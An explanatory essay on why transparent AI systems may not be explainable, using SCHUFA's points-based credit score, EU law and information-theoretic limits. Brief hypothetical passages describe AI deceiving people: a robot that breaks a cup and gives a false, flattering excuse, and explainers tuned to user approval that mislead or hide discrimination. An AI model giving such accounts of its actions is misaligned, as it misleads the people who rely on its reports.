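# Why a fully transparent AI system may still not be explainable to its users

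## What is the difference between a transparent system and an explainable one?

People ask for transparency and explainability in automated systems such as credit scores, medical software, robots, driverless cars and language models. A system is transparent when people can inspect its workings: its code, its parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output), its rules, the data behind it and the records of what it did. A system is explainable to a particular person when that person can come to understand what it did and why. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) note in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* that many writers use the two words interchangeably.

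The distinction mattered less for expert systems, the first commercial AI. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) recounts that these systems stored knowledge as symbols and reached conclusions by a chain of reasoning that a person could follow. Today's dominant systems are neural networks, which learn the values of millions of parameters or more from data. A person who looks at those values learns almost nothing about why one input led to one output. The field of explainable AI (XAI) grew up to explain such systems. Meanwhile, transparency became the most common demand in AI ethics. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey that found it in 73 of 84 sets of guidelines.

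### A credit score with a published formula

Even a system much simpler than a neural network, such as one that only adds up points, can be hard for people to understand. In March 2026, SCHUFA, a private company that holds credit data on nearly every adult in Germany, replaced its old score with one it calls the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. The new score is the sum of points from twelve criteria and ranges from 100 to 999. Time at the current address adds between 0 points (up to seven months) and 94 points (twenty years or more), and a record with no payment defaults adds 264. SCHUFA says people can work out their own score without any statistical expertise.

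Germany's consumer advice centres still received complaints. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis by the centres' national federation, vzbv, covers cases from March to May. A consumer in Saxony wrote that people could not see which factors had changed their rating or how to improve it. One in Bavaria asked SCHUFA specific questions about the calculation and got a general description. Another, in Hesse, asked what his flat had to do with his finances. A consumer in Lower Saxony, who had more than 300,000 euros at hand and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695.

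vzbv chose striking cases, so they give no idea of how common the trouble is. They also don't all show the same trouble. The consumer in Hesse has understood the rule perfectly well and thinks it is a bad rule. The one in Saxony wants something that the points table doesn't contain. His question is why the rating changed, and for anyone whose rating fell when SCHUFA switched systems, the answer has to compare two formulas. The table covers only the new one.

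The published formula also does not cover the loan decision itself. Banks combine the score with other data, so an applicant may know her exact score and still not know why a bank turned her down.

### The basic terms

Transparency, in its plainest sense, is openness to inspection, whether or not anyone understands what they see. An explanation is information given to a person to help them understand what a system did and why, such as "you lost 35 points because you applied for a credit card in March". Explainability is a system's capacity to become understandable to a given person, about a given matter, in a given situation. If a statistician and a 22-year-old with a first bank account look at the same points table, the system may be explainable to only one of them. Explainability does not guarantee that the person will notice, follow or accept the explanation.

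An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily have one quality without the other. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a pair of programs, one that chooses actions and another that generates explanations of strategy after training on explanations from human players. The second program's explanations can sound right to any player and still misdescribe why the first program acted. Lipton notes that people also give such explanations, as in college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination.

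A justification gives a good reason for an action, but doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Gyevnar and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian and reports that stopping was lawful and safe. That is a good reason to stop, but it doesn't show what in the car's processing made it stop.

A mental model is a person's own picture of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. Germans had a mental model of SCHUFA long before they saw a points table, and it was mostly wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports a survey by the comparison site Verivox in which only about one respondent in ten had a broadly correct idea of how SCHUFA works out creditworthiness. Typical mistakes were believing that a high income or savings improve the score. This helps explain the complaint from the consumer with 300,000 euros, because a score of 695 looks like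 an error to anyone who believes that savings count. The survey came out within days of the new score, so it mostly measures what people already believed, not what they later learned from the points table.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. Lipton adds that it matters which cases a system gets right, as well as how often it is right. For example, a care robot might never miss a medicine reminder but often miss a fall. A resident who relies on it for reminders and keeps an alarm button for falls has calibrated trust, but would be trusting it too much if they threw the button away.

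### Lipton's three senses of transparency

"Open to inspection" leaves unclear what an inspector should learn by looking. Lipton, writing about machine-learning models, ties transparency more closely to understanding than ordinary usage does, and distinguishes three senses of the word.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. SCHUFA's score easily meets this standard because it takes only twelve look-ups and eleven additions. Kieser and colleagues describe a classroom program that predicts whether a student will pass a physics exam from two measurements, knowledge of physics and knowledge of how to tackle problems. A teacher can trace by hand what each measurement contributed to the prediction.

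What counts as a reasonable time is a matter of judgement, but human patience is limited, so Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently understandable. A linear model only adds up weighted inputs, yet nobody can follow it if there are enough of them, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an enormous decision tree (a branching series of questions). Following one decision is also different from understanding the whole model. A balanced tree with 4,096 end points settles any single case in twelve yes-or-no questions, so a person could check their own result in a minute without ever getting an overview of the tree.

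Decomposability, Lipton's second sense of transparency, means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A branch in a medical decision tree, for example, might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure above 150. A model can have this property and still be far too large for a person to step through. The meanings can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who sees a positive weight may wrongly conclude that the vaccine causes flu, even though the model's weight is reported correctly.

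Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, training provably settles on one unique solution. For deep neural networks, Lipton found no comparable guarantee that training would work on a new problem.

Of these senses, only simulatability requires that a person be able to follow the whole model at once. Decomposability also depends on people, since each part has to be intuitive to someone, but they can consider the parts one at a time. Algorithmic transparency does not depend on what users understand, since a proof of convergence holds whether or not a loan applicant knows about it.

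Even a simulatable system may not be explainable. Someone can do the twelve look-ups correctly and have no idea why twenty years at one address should earn 94 points. SCHUFA's statistical reason is that people who have lived only a short time at an address run a higher risk of payment difficulties. An applicant who has just moved for a better-paid job may well find that irrelevant. Gyevnar and colleagues write that a simple linear model is not explainable on its own, because its weights "will likely mean nothing" to a layperson.

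### Rival definitions

Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, defend using "transparency" to mean plain disclosure, so that a perfectly transparent system shares all its source code and training data. They prefer transparency to explainability because they think only transparency can be measured objectively. They regard explaining complex systems as close to hopeless, partly because clients in their own consulting projects sometimes preferred the simple explanation to the more accurate model behind it. They argue that users should instead rely on rigorous testing, much as patients rely on clinical trials of drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and that the purpose of disclosure is to let outsiders run the tests. The comparison with drugs is a good answer for users who ask whether a system works, but a poor one for SCHUFA's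 customers, who were asking why they got a score such as 695.

By contrast, a 2021 draft standard for the IEEE, a professional body that sets technical standards, includes the recipient in its definition of transparency. As Winfield and colleagues describe the draft, transparency is a transfer of information from an autonomous system (a machine or program that acts with little or no human supervision) or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in "a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Giving a hospital patient source code therefore doesn't count as transparency. The draft defines explainability as the portion of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

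The draft distinguishes five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For robots, two of the scales look roughly like this:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
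| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | No definition yet | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

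For investigators, each level includes the ones below it, while for users, a designer can choose which levels to include. Winfield and colleagues value the "what if" function because a person who can ask a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" can build a mental model of it. They don't want every robot to have this function, because some are simple enough not to need it. Their hypothetical hospital vacuum cleaner has so few behaviours that warning lights and sounds are enough.

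The scheme's definition depends on what is meaningful to the stakeholder, but an assessor checks only whether a feature is demonstrably present. A manual that no user has ever opened can therefore earn level 1, and level 1 for a single group is enough for compliance. The working group also left open whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but still not understand what the parts do together, as is normal with deep neural networks.

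Gyevnar and colleagues, who come from informatics and law, focus more on what transparency is for. They argue that researchers in explainable AI treat transparency as a property of an algorithm and a goal in itself, whereas in European law it is a means to wider ends such as accountability and human rights. They call this mismatch the "transparency gap". Different ends may need different kinds of openness. A trustworthy system gives its user good reasons to accept an output, while an accountable one lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. Explainable AI is only one of the means to the law's ends, alongside documentation of datasets, logs of the system's operation and ways to contest a decision.

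They worked mainly from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which lawmakers later amended, but their argument does not depend on the wording of any one article. One of vzbv's cases illustrates it. A SCHUFA customer wanted the recorded age of his address corrected, and SCHUFA would do this only if he provided a registration certificate, which costs money. He knew which entry he wanted to change and which criterion it affected, but understanding the score did not help him get the entry corrected.

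*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) separates explanation from disclosure altogether. Esposito, a sociologist, builds on Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which thoughts never pass from one person to another and each listener makes their own sense of what others say. When a colleague explains why she was late, her listeners get a further statement that suits the question, not access to her neurons or private thoughts. The explanation succeeds if they understand enough to respond, object or elaborate. Esposito argues that machines can do the same. After the decision, a separate process produces a reformulation for whoever is asking, and the system stays as opaque as it was. Demanding more than this would hold machines to a standard that people don't apply to one another.

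Esposito accepts that the information in such an explanation will usually differ from the information the machine used, and that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the results well. But suppose a lender's program rejects people because of their postcode, and a second program, built to explain the decisions, gives short credit histories as the reason. The applicant understands, responds and objects, so the communication has worked by Esposito's test, even though the applicant is objecting to the wrong thing. Esposito wants explanations that let people contest decisions, and it is hard to see how they could do so with explanations that nobody has checked against the system.

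Like her, Lipton starts from the possibility that people may make decisions through one process and explain them through another. He warns that if people's stated reasons have hidden discrimination, a program that developers tune to satisfy its audience could do the same on a much larger scale.

### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the disagreement here is about words. Suppose a neural network's maker publishes its code, training data and every parameter. Rozario and Čevora would call the network transparent, but under the IEEE draft it isn't, at least for ordinary users. Neither side thinks that ordinary users understand it, so they differ only over what to call it. Gyevnar and colleagues reserve "explainable" for systems whose output comes with an automatically generated explanation. A formula that a bank clerk can explain to a customer fails their definition, but it passes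 if explainability only means that the customer can come to understand it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, borrows another pair of terms that come close to the distinction between transparent and explainable. An interpretable system lets users study how inputs map mathematically onto outputs, and a comprehensible one offers words or images they can make sense of, even if its inner workings are opaque.

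The disagreement over whether an explanation has to be faithful matters in practice, because a company that sided with Esposito would build different software from one that sided with Lipton. People also disagree about whether users need explanations at all once independent experts have tested a system. Rozario and Čevora think testing serves users better, but the IEEE draft's "why did you just do that?" function makes sense only if they are wrong. Researchers can help answer this second question by checking whether people who get explanations use a system more sensibly than people who don't.

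### The four combinations

A system's transparency depends on what its owner lets others see, while its explainability depends on what a given person can understand. Either can therefore change without the other.

One criterion in the SCHUFA score is both transparent and explainable. It covers a person's enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards over the past twelve months. SCHUFA awards 117 points for none, 82 for one, 44 for two and 0 for three or more. It counts several within 28 days as one. Someone with 44 points instead of 117 can get a full explanation in one sentence and check it themselves.

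A large neural network whose parameters are all public is transparent, but it is explainable to almost no one. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but as Rabiza says, examining one neuron in isolation reveals little about how it contributes to the behaviour of the whole network. Specialists are making progress. Researchers at Anthropic broke down one layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, which are patterns that people could name, such as legal language or Hebrew text. Rabiza thinks work like this makes networks easier for technically skilled people to study but doesn't necessarily make them comprehensible to others. Any explanation short enough for an ordinary user would have to omit most of those features.

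Opaque systems can be explainable. A scoring firm can keep its formula secret and still tell a customer that she would have passed with one fewer late payment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the duty to explain automated credit decisions in 2025. According to the SAFE Finance Blog, the court found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed step-by-step account was sufficient, and suggested showing people how changes in particular data would have altered their score, as in this example. But if the formula is secret, the customer has to take the firm's word that the explanation matches it.

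In the case behind that ruling, the customer's score was both opaque and unexplainable to her. An Austrian mobile phone company refused her a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that the firm gave her no "meaningful information about the logic involved" and no adequate reason for withholding it. The mathematics need not have prevented the firm from explaining the score. The court's own summary, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that she is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. Such an explanation would make the score explainable to her even if the firm never published its formula.

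## What must happen before an explanation has reached its user?

The woman whom the Austrian phone company turned down is entitled to an explanation she can understand, but a firm can send an explanation that never reaches its user. It may sit in a log that nobody opens, or appear on a car's screen while the driver is watching the road. Researchers working on explainable robots and software agents have therefore divided explaining into stages, so that they can tell where it failed.

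### Generation, communication and reception

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) reviews 62 papers from the decade up to 2018 and divides explanation into three stages, taken from an earlier framework. In generation, the system works out a reason for what it did. An agent built around explicit goals can simply cite the goal it was pursuing. In communication, the system turns that reason into something a person can see or hear, such as a sentence, a picture, a light or a movement. The paper defines the third stage, reception, by how well the user understands the explanation.

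Most of the reviewed work focused on the system rather than its users. Only 16% of the papers adapted explanations to the particular user. Some 32% contained no evaluation and another 9% relied on algorithmic measures, so about four in ten did not test their explanations on people. Many of the user studies covered only simple scenarios.

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, cite this scheme but describe its last stage as "acceptance of explanation by the user". This changes when an explanation counts as complete, because a user can understand an explanation perfectly and still reject it.

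In their example, the owner of a household robot asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If the owner asks why, there are at least two good answers. The robot can give a cause, which is that the owner's younger brother drank the cold one this morning, or a purpose, which is that the owner can then have a cold drink when going out later. Which answer helps depends on what the owner already believes, so the robot has to estimate the owner's mental model before it can choose.

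Sakai and Nagai put this into symbols. Let ε be the missing information, meaning whatever the owner would have to learn in order to expect the trip to the pantry. The robot can't put ε directly into the owner's head. It encodes ε in words or pictures and the owner decodes them, so what the owner adds to their mental model is dec(enc(ε)). In simplified notation:

M + dec(enc(ε)) → M′

Here M is the owner's mental model before the explanation and M′ is the model afterwards. The explanation has worked if someone reasoning from M′ would arrive at the robot's actual plan. The robot controls how it encodes the explanation, but not how the owner decodes it. "Your brother drank it" fails if the owner takes "it" to mean the orange juice, even though the robot picked the right fact and used plain English. Sakai and Nagai also found no method at the time that estimated what a person has in mind well,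 so the robot has to guess at M too.

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) turns the chain into a cycle of generation, communication, comprehension and optimization. In comprehension, the recipient compares the explanation with what they expected, fits it into their view of the world and acts on it. In optimization, the system uses the outcome to improve later explanations. It might drop a detail that users find redundant, or switch to another medium when someone asks for more. Anjomshoae and colleagues had already drawn an arrow from reception back to generation, because one message is often not enough. Sado and colleagues add an algorithm, such as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), that tunes all the earlier stages.

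This is an untested research plan, and much depends on what the algorithm is rewarded for. Sado and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal, who found that users' judgments of how good an explanation was did not match how much it helped them. A system that learned from users' ratings could therefore become better at pleasing people without informing them any better.

### One message in a driverless car

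Receiving an explanation involves several steps, which a single message can illustrate. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a passenger on her way to work in an autonomous car. A traffic management system notifies her that there are construction works on her usual route and that another road would be faster. The car then changes course. The system sends the message before she has noticed anything odd, to save her time and mental effort.

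The system first has to generate the reason. The route planner has compared travel times over many stretches of road, and the system has to identify the roadworks as the reason it left the usual route. If a traffic jam further on would have ruled out that route anyway, the message about the roadworks would be true but not faithful, because the car would have turned off even without them.

Communication comes next, which involves choosing the wording, channel and timing. A spoken message is no use to a deaf passenger. A message that arrives after the turn leaves Alice wondering for half a minute whether the car has gone wrong.

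Alice also has to notice the message. If it appears and fades while she is answering email, the system will log the explanation as delivered even though she missed it. Making her tap "OK" wouldn't show that she had read it, because people often tap "OK" without reading.

Then she has to understand it. One way to check is to ask her what the car will do tomorrow if the roadworks have finished. Her mental model is right on this point if she expects the car to go back to its usual road. If she thinks it will never use that road again, she has misunderstood the explanation despite reading all of it.

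Acceptance can fail in two ways. Alice may understand the message but not believe it, because she walked down that street an hour ago and saw no roadworks. Or she may believe it but find that it doesn't answer her question. If she wanted to know why the car chose the road past the school when the ring road was free, the roadworks explain only why the car left its old route.

Finally, Alice may accept the explanation and still dislike the decision, because she was going to buy bread on the usual road. The explanation is fine in that case, and she needs a button that changes the route rather than a better explanation.

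These steps are worth separating because they need different fixes. A louder chime helps users notice an explanation and a clearer sentence helps them understand it, but neither will persuade someone who thinks the roadworks don't exist. Evidence is more useful for that. In a companion scene by Leue and colleagues, the driver of an emergency vehicle gets live pictures of a junction along with the suggested route, so he can check the plan himself.

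### A definition that includes the person

Requirements engineers work out what software has to do before anyone writes it. They can't use the requirement "The system shall be explainable", because nobody could test it. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) show what is missing with the example of a car's navigation system. The system sends the driver off the motorway and straight back on at the next opportunity, which looks silly. It does so because it has received a radio message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find this reason in the message log, but the log explains nothing to an average driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident might explain the detour to them.

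So the same information can be an explanation in one form but not another, and for one group of people but not another. Bohlender and Köhl also insist that a person must actually understand, not just think she does. They suggest looking at effects, for instance whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading an explanation of it. They also point out that such tests are weak, because an engineer who is handed the finished fix can repair the bug without understanding it.

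Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) added the situation to the definition in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) reworked it in *Exploring Explainability* after a review of 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. In their version, a system is explainable to an addressee A, about an aspect X, in a given context, exactly when some explainer can give A information that enables A to understand X in that context.

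For Alice, S is the car, X is the change of route and C is the minute before the turn. Changing any one of these can change whether the system is explainable to her. For example, the car might be explainable to her with respect to its route but not its braking for a plastic bag. The context keeps the definition from being trivial, because with enough time and teaching Alice could probably understand almost anything about the car. The explanation can also come from someone other than the system, such as a bank clerk who takes a customer through SCHUFA's points table. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to inspect the system, so transparency is not part of it.

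In August 2026, Leue and colleagues compared these definitions with several others and proposed a unified one for systems that explain themselves. The wordings differ in how much they demand:

| Definition of | What the explanation does for the person | Condition on the information |
|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Makes any representative member of the target group understand | None in the definition |
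| Chazette and colleagues | Enables the addressee to understand | None in the definition |
| Leue and colleagues | Measurably contributes to a representative member's understanding, in view of a particular goal | Must be provably correct |

Leue and colleagues also separate the system that explains from the system it explains, and give each its own context. In their example, Bob tries several times to order from a smart coffee machine and gives up. Later, in a different place, he learns from his phone app that the machine was still cleaning itself. Here the app is the explaining system and the machine is the explained system. A system is self-explainable when the explaining and explained systems are the same.

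"Contributes" is realistic, since people often need several exchanges before they understand. By itself it is a very weak requirement, because almost any true sentence about a car contributes something. Adding "measurably" makes the requirement stricter, but then it is unclear whether Alice has had an explanation if she understands the message perfectly and nobody measures anything.

The requirement that an explanation be "provably correct" is harder to defend. Leue and colleagues reason that engineers build systems from models, so a system can derive its explanations from those models. But they concede that a model of the surroundings can't be completely correct, and Alice's message is about the surroundings, so no proof will establish that the workmen are still there. It is also hard to see how anything could count as an explanation for a neural network that nobody has a verified model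 of. Leue and colleagues grant that an explanation doesn't strictly need these extra conditions, which they added because they consider explanations based on false information undesirable. Their proposal therefore works better as a description of good explanations than as a definition of explanations in general.

For all their differences, none of the definitions in the table requires the person to accept the explanation.

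### Should acceptance be a condition?

There is a decent case that an explanation hasn't reached its user until the user believes it. People ask for explanations to learn something, and they don't learn it if they don't believe what they're told. If Alice doesn't believe the car's message about roadworks, she understands its plans no better than before, and now she also distrusts its messages. Sakai and Nagai point out that people don't easily give up a firm belief on someone else's word, and that they have to trust the explainer fully before they will. People tend to give robots some trust at first because they assume that robots don't lie and have their facts right, but that belief changes with experience.

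The definition by Chazette and colleagues gives this argument some further support. It requires the addressee to understand the aspect X, which in Alice's case is the change of route, not the sentence about it. If she understands the sentence but dismisses it, she still doesn't know why the car turned. Understanding therefore seems to involve some degree of belief.

The word "enables" answers most of this objection. Information can put Alice in a position to understand even if she doesn't use it, just as a timetable enables people to catch a train even if they decide not to. The objection is stronger against Köhl and colleagues, who require that the explanation actually make representative users understand, because a reasonable but sceptical user would count against the system. Even then, Alice needs a true belief about why the car turned, and she can get it by looking out of the window,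 without having to take the message on trust.

The main problem with requiring acceptance is that users can accept false explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. The judge believes that the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An explanation that made no sense would at least have put the judge on guard. The risk is greatest with programs that, like the one in Lipton's example, learn to explain from human-written explanations.

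Sakai and Nagai give the example of a household robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty, or that today is the owner's birthday. The owner would probably like the birthday explanation better than any honest one, at least until they learned that the robot had broken the cup. But Sakai and Nagai don't think every inaccurate explanation is harmful. A robot that has solved a hard mathematics problem with a complex formula might use a drawing to explain the solution to its owner, and they see little wrong with that. The drawing helps the owner follow the solution, and would mislead only someone who wanted to know how the robot had found the solution.

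Requiring users to accept an explanation is just as much of a problem in the reverse case. Sakai and Nagai imagine a program that diagnoses influenza and gives a scraped knee as the reason. No sensible adult would be convinced, even if the program really did base its diagnosis on the knee. But the explanation helps the patient a great deal, because it shows her that she shouldn't rely on the diagnosis. If acceptance were required, the program would count as unexplainable, and its developers could make it count as explainable by changing the stated reason to joint pain without changing how the program makes its diagnoses.

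Measuring how well users do with an explanation, rather than what they think of it, doesn't measure its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this by inventing a program that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and do better at their task. The highlighting helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, but it has nothing to do with how the program reached its answer.

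They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, since anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. This is a little too strong, because experimenters can build a system whose reasoning they know in advance and check whether the explanations match it. But the argument holds for Alice, the judge and the patient, who have only the explanation to go on.

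Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", because any explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and will deviate from it for some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular task or kind of input, and to decide when that is good enough. Under this standard, which is more workable than provable correctness, the judge needs to know how often explanations of this kind are wrong about cases like the one in front of him. He can't learn that from how convinced he feels.

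It therefore makes more sense to treat acceptance as a step in the chain than as part of the definition. Designers have good reason to record whether users accept an explanation, since a faithful explanation that everyone rejects does little good. But they need to compare the result with a separate measure of faithfulness, because a high acceptance rate is good news only if the same users would reject a bad explanation.

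They also need to ask about the explanation and the decision separately, because an answer to "were you satisfied?" could refer to either. Someone who has just been refused a loan may give a clear explanation a low mark. The SCHUFA customer in Hesse understood the rule about his flat and objected to it. Alice, by contrast, could be delighted with the faster route but not believe the explanation about the roadworks.

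### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, treats understanding a decision and objecting to it as separate matters. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, Article 22(3) lets her ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to the "meaningful information" that the Austrian scoring firm failed to give. Article 12(1) requires that information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible.

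The Court of Justice read these articles together on 27 February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). It held that the person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce a result such as a credit profile. Neither a complex formula nor a step-by-step account is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest decisions effectively, which they can't do if they don't understand how a decision came about.

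"Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and "intelligible" requires that the person be able to understand it. The court did not require her to accept the explanation or agree with the score. The right to contest a decision would be pointless if everyone who understood it had to agree with it. A firm therefore meets its duty by giving a faithful explanation the customer can understand, even if she stays furious, but not by soothing her with an unfaithful one.

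The judgment also distinguishes explanation from disclosure. A firm that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. The formula may therefore go to an official who can examine it, while the customer gets an explanation she can follow.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate articles for the deployers of an AI system and the people affected by their decisions. Article 13 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, such as a bank with a credit-scoring program. The system's provider must make its operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that they can understand. Article 86 covers people affected by decisions based on the system's output, including decisions made by a human.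 If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right only if she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, so these explanations will go almost entirely to people who disagree with the decision.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under changes that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. Article 13 applies from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as toys. Article 86 keeps its August 2026 date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk,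 so it is unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

Even then, neither article would help Alice much. The Act leaves the requirements for AI in cars to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. The traffic management system that sent her the message might count as high-risk if it served as a safety component of road traffic. But Article 13 would then help the authority that runs the system, and Article 86 expressly excludes that category.

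## Why must a short explanation leave something out?

The Court of Justice wants explanations of automated decisions to be concise and true to the procedure that a firm actually applied. A firm can manage both for a score with twelve criteria, but the two demands conflict for a large neural network because a faithful explanation would contain far more than people can absorb.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) compares the size of a language model with how much a person can read and remember. If a model's code and parameters are public, they already amount to a complete account of its behaviour. A small model has about seven billion parameters, or 56 billion bits at 8 bits each. Someone who read day and night at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the parameters once would take around fourteen years. Nobody could remember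 them all, since the world record for memorising pi, 70,000 digits, comes to only 233,000 bits.

If models keep growing while people's capacity to take in information stays the same, explanations have to compress more and so lose more detail. Pictures help because people often take them in faster than text, but a picture of a given size also has to compress more as the model grows.

This argument is broadly right, but how much there is to explain depends on the length of the shortest complete description of the network's behaviour, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of that. Engineers can often remove a large part of a trained network with little effect on its performance. In an extreme case, a network with a billion parameters might have learned only to copy its input, and "it copies its input" would describe its behaviour completely.

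### Complexity and distortion

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suzuki and Wang give the example of the string "01" repeated a million times. It is two million characters long, but a one-line program can print it. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so it is useful for proving theorems but not for measuring real systems.

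A description is lossless if the original can be fully recovered from it, and lossy otherwise. Distortion measures how far the recovered version is from the original, for instance by the share of cases it gets wrong. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes the trade-off between length and distortion as a curve. For any given level of distortion, a description needs a minimum number of bits, however it is worded.

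### A robot with eight sensors

Suppose a hospital delivery robot has eight sensors, each either on or off. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible situations, and in each one the robot either stops or goes. A full table of its behaviour takes one bit per situation, or 256 bits.

Suppose somebody explains the robot with a one-line rule that says it stops exactly when the front sensor detects something. The rule is right in 240 situations and wrong in the other 16, or 6.25%. It takes only 3 bits to communicate if the listener already knows that it will name one of the eight sensors.

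A complete explanation must also include the exceptions. If the 16 exceptions follow no pattern, the explanation has to specify which 16 of the 256 situations they are. There are about 10²⁵ possible sets, so this takes log₂ C(256, 16) ≈ 83 bits.

| Explanation | Approximate length in bits | Situations it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | 3 | 16 |
| The rule and 8 of the exceptions | 52 | 8 |
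| The rule and all 16 exceptions | 86 | 0 |
| The full table | 256 | 0 |

The third explanation is only a third as long as the table, but it loses nothing because shortening an explanation does no damage if it only removes repetition. This robot's table is repetitive because one rule covers most of it. At about 86 bits, no repetition is left, and shortening the explanation further introduces errors. Even 86 bits is a lot for a person, since hardly anyone would remember a rule followed by a list of 16 unrelated combinations of sensor readings.

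The exceptions take 83 bits to specify only because they have no pattern. Suppose a different robot stops when something is in front, and also stops with nothing in front if its lid is open, its load is unbalanced and the floor is wet. These conditions fix four of the eight sensors and leave the other four free, so they too cover 2⁴ = 16 situations, and the one-line rule is wrong as often for this robot as for the first. But one extra clause corrects the rule, and it takes only about 10 bits, six to pick out the four sensors and four to give their settings. We therefore can't tell how hard a system is to explain by counting the exceptions.

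### How much harm the omissions do

The 6.25% figure is calculated as if all 256 situations were equally common, which is unrealistic. If the 16 exceptions together come up once in 10,000 decisions, the one-line rule correctly predicts what the robot does 99.99% of the time. But on a ward where they make up half of the robot's decisions, the rule is right only half the time.

The severity of an error matters as well as its frequency. Say the robot makes 1,000 decisions a day and meets an exception once in 10,000, so that the rule misleads somebody about every ten days. If the robot stops when a nurse expected it to go, she loses a few seconds. If she relies on the rule and steps in front of the robot expecting it to stop, and it keeps going, she may get hurt. A sensible measure of distortion multiplies the probability of each error by its severity and adds up the results.

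The person writing the explanation has some choice about what to leave out. Suppose only one of the 16 exceptions is dangerous. Naming one situation out of 256 takes 8 bits, so the rule plus a warning about that exception takes 11 bits and leaves 15 errors, all harmless. The warning lowers the error rate only from 6.25% to 5.9%, so a designer who looked only at that rate might well cut the warning to save space.

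### Every simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that, like the one-line rule, gives its own output for every input. The "complexity gap theorem" states that if an explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the system's by more than a small constant, their outputs must differ for at least one input.

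An explanation simpler than the system must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the system, so the system would be just as simple.

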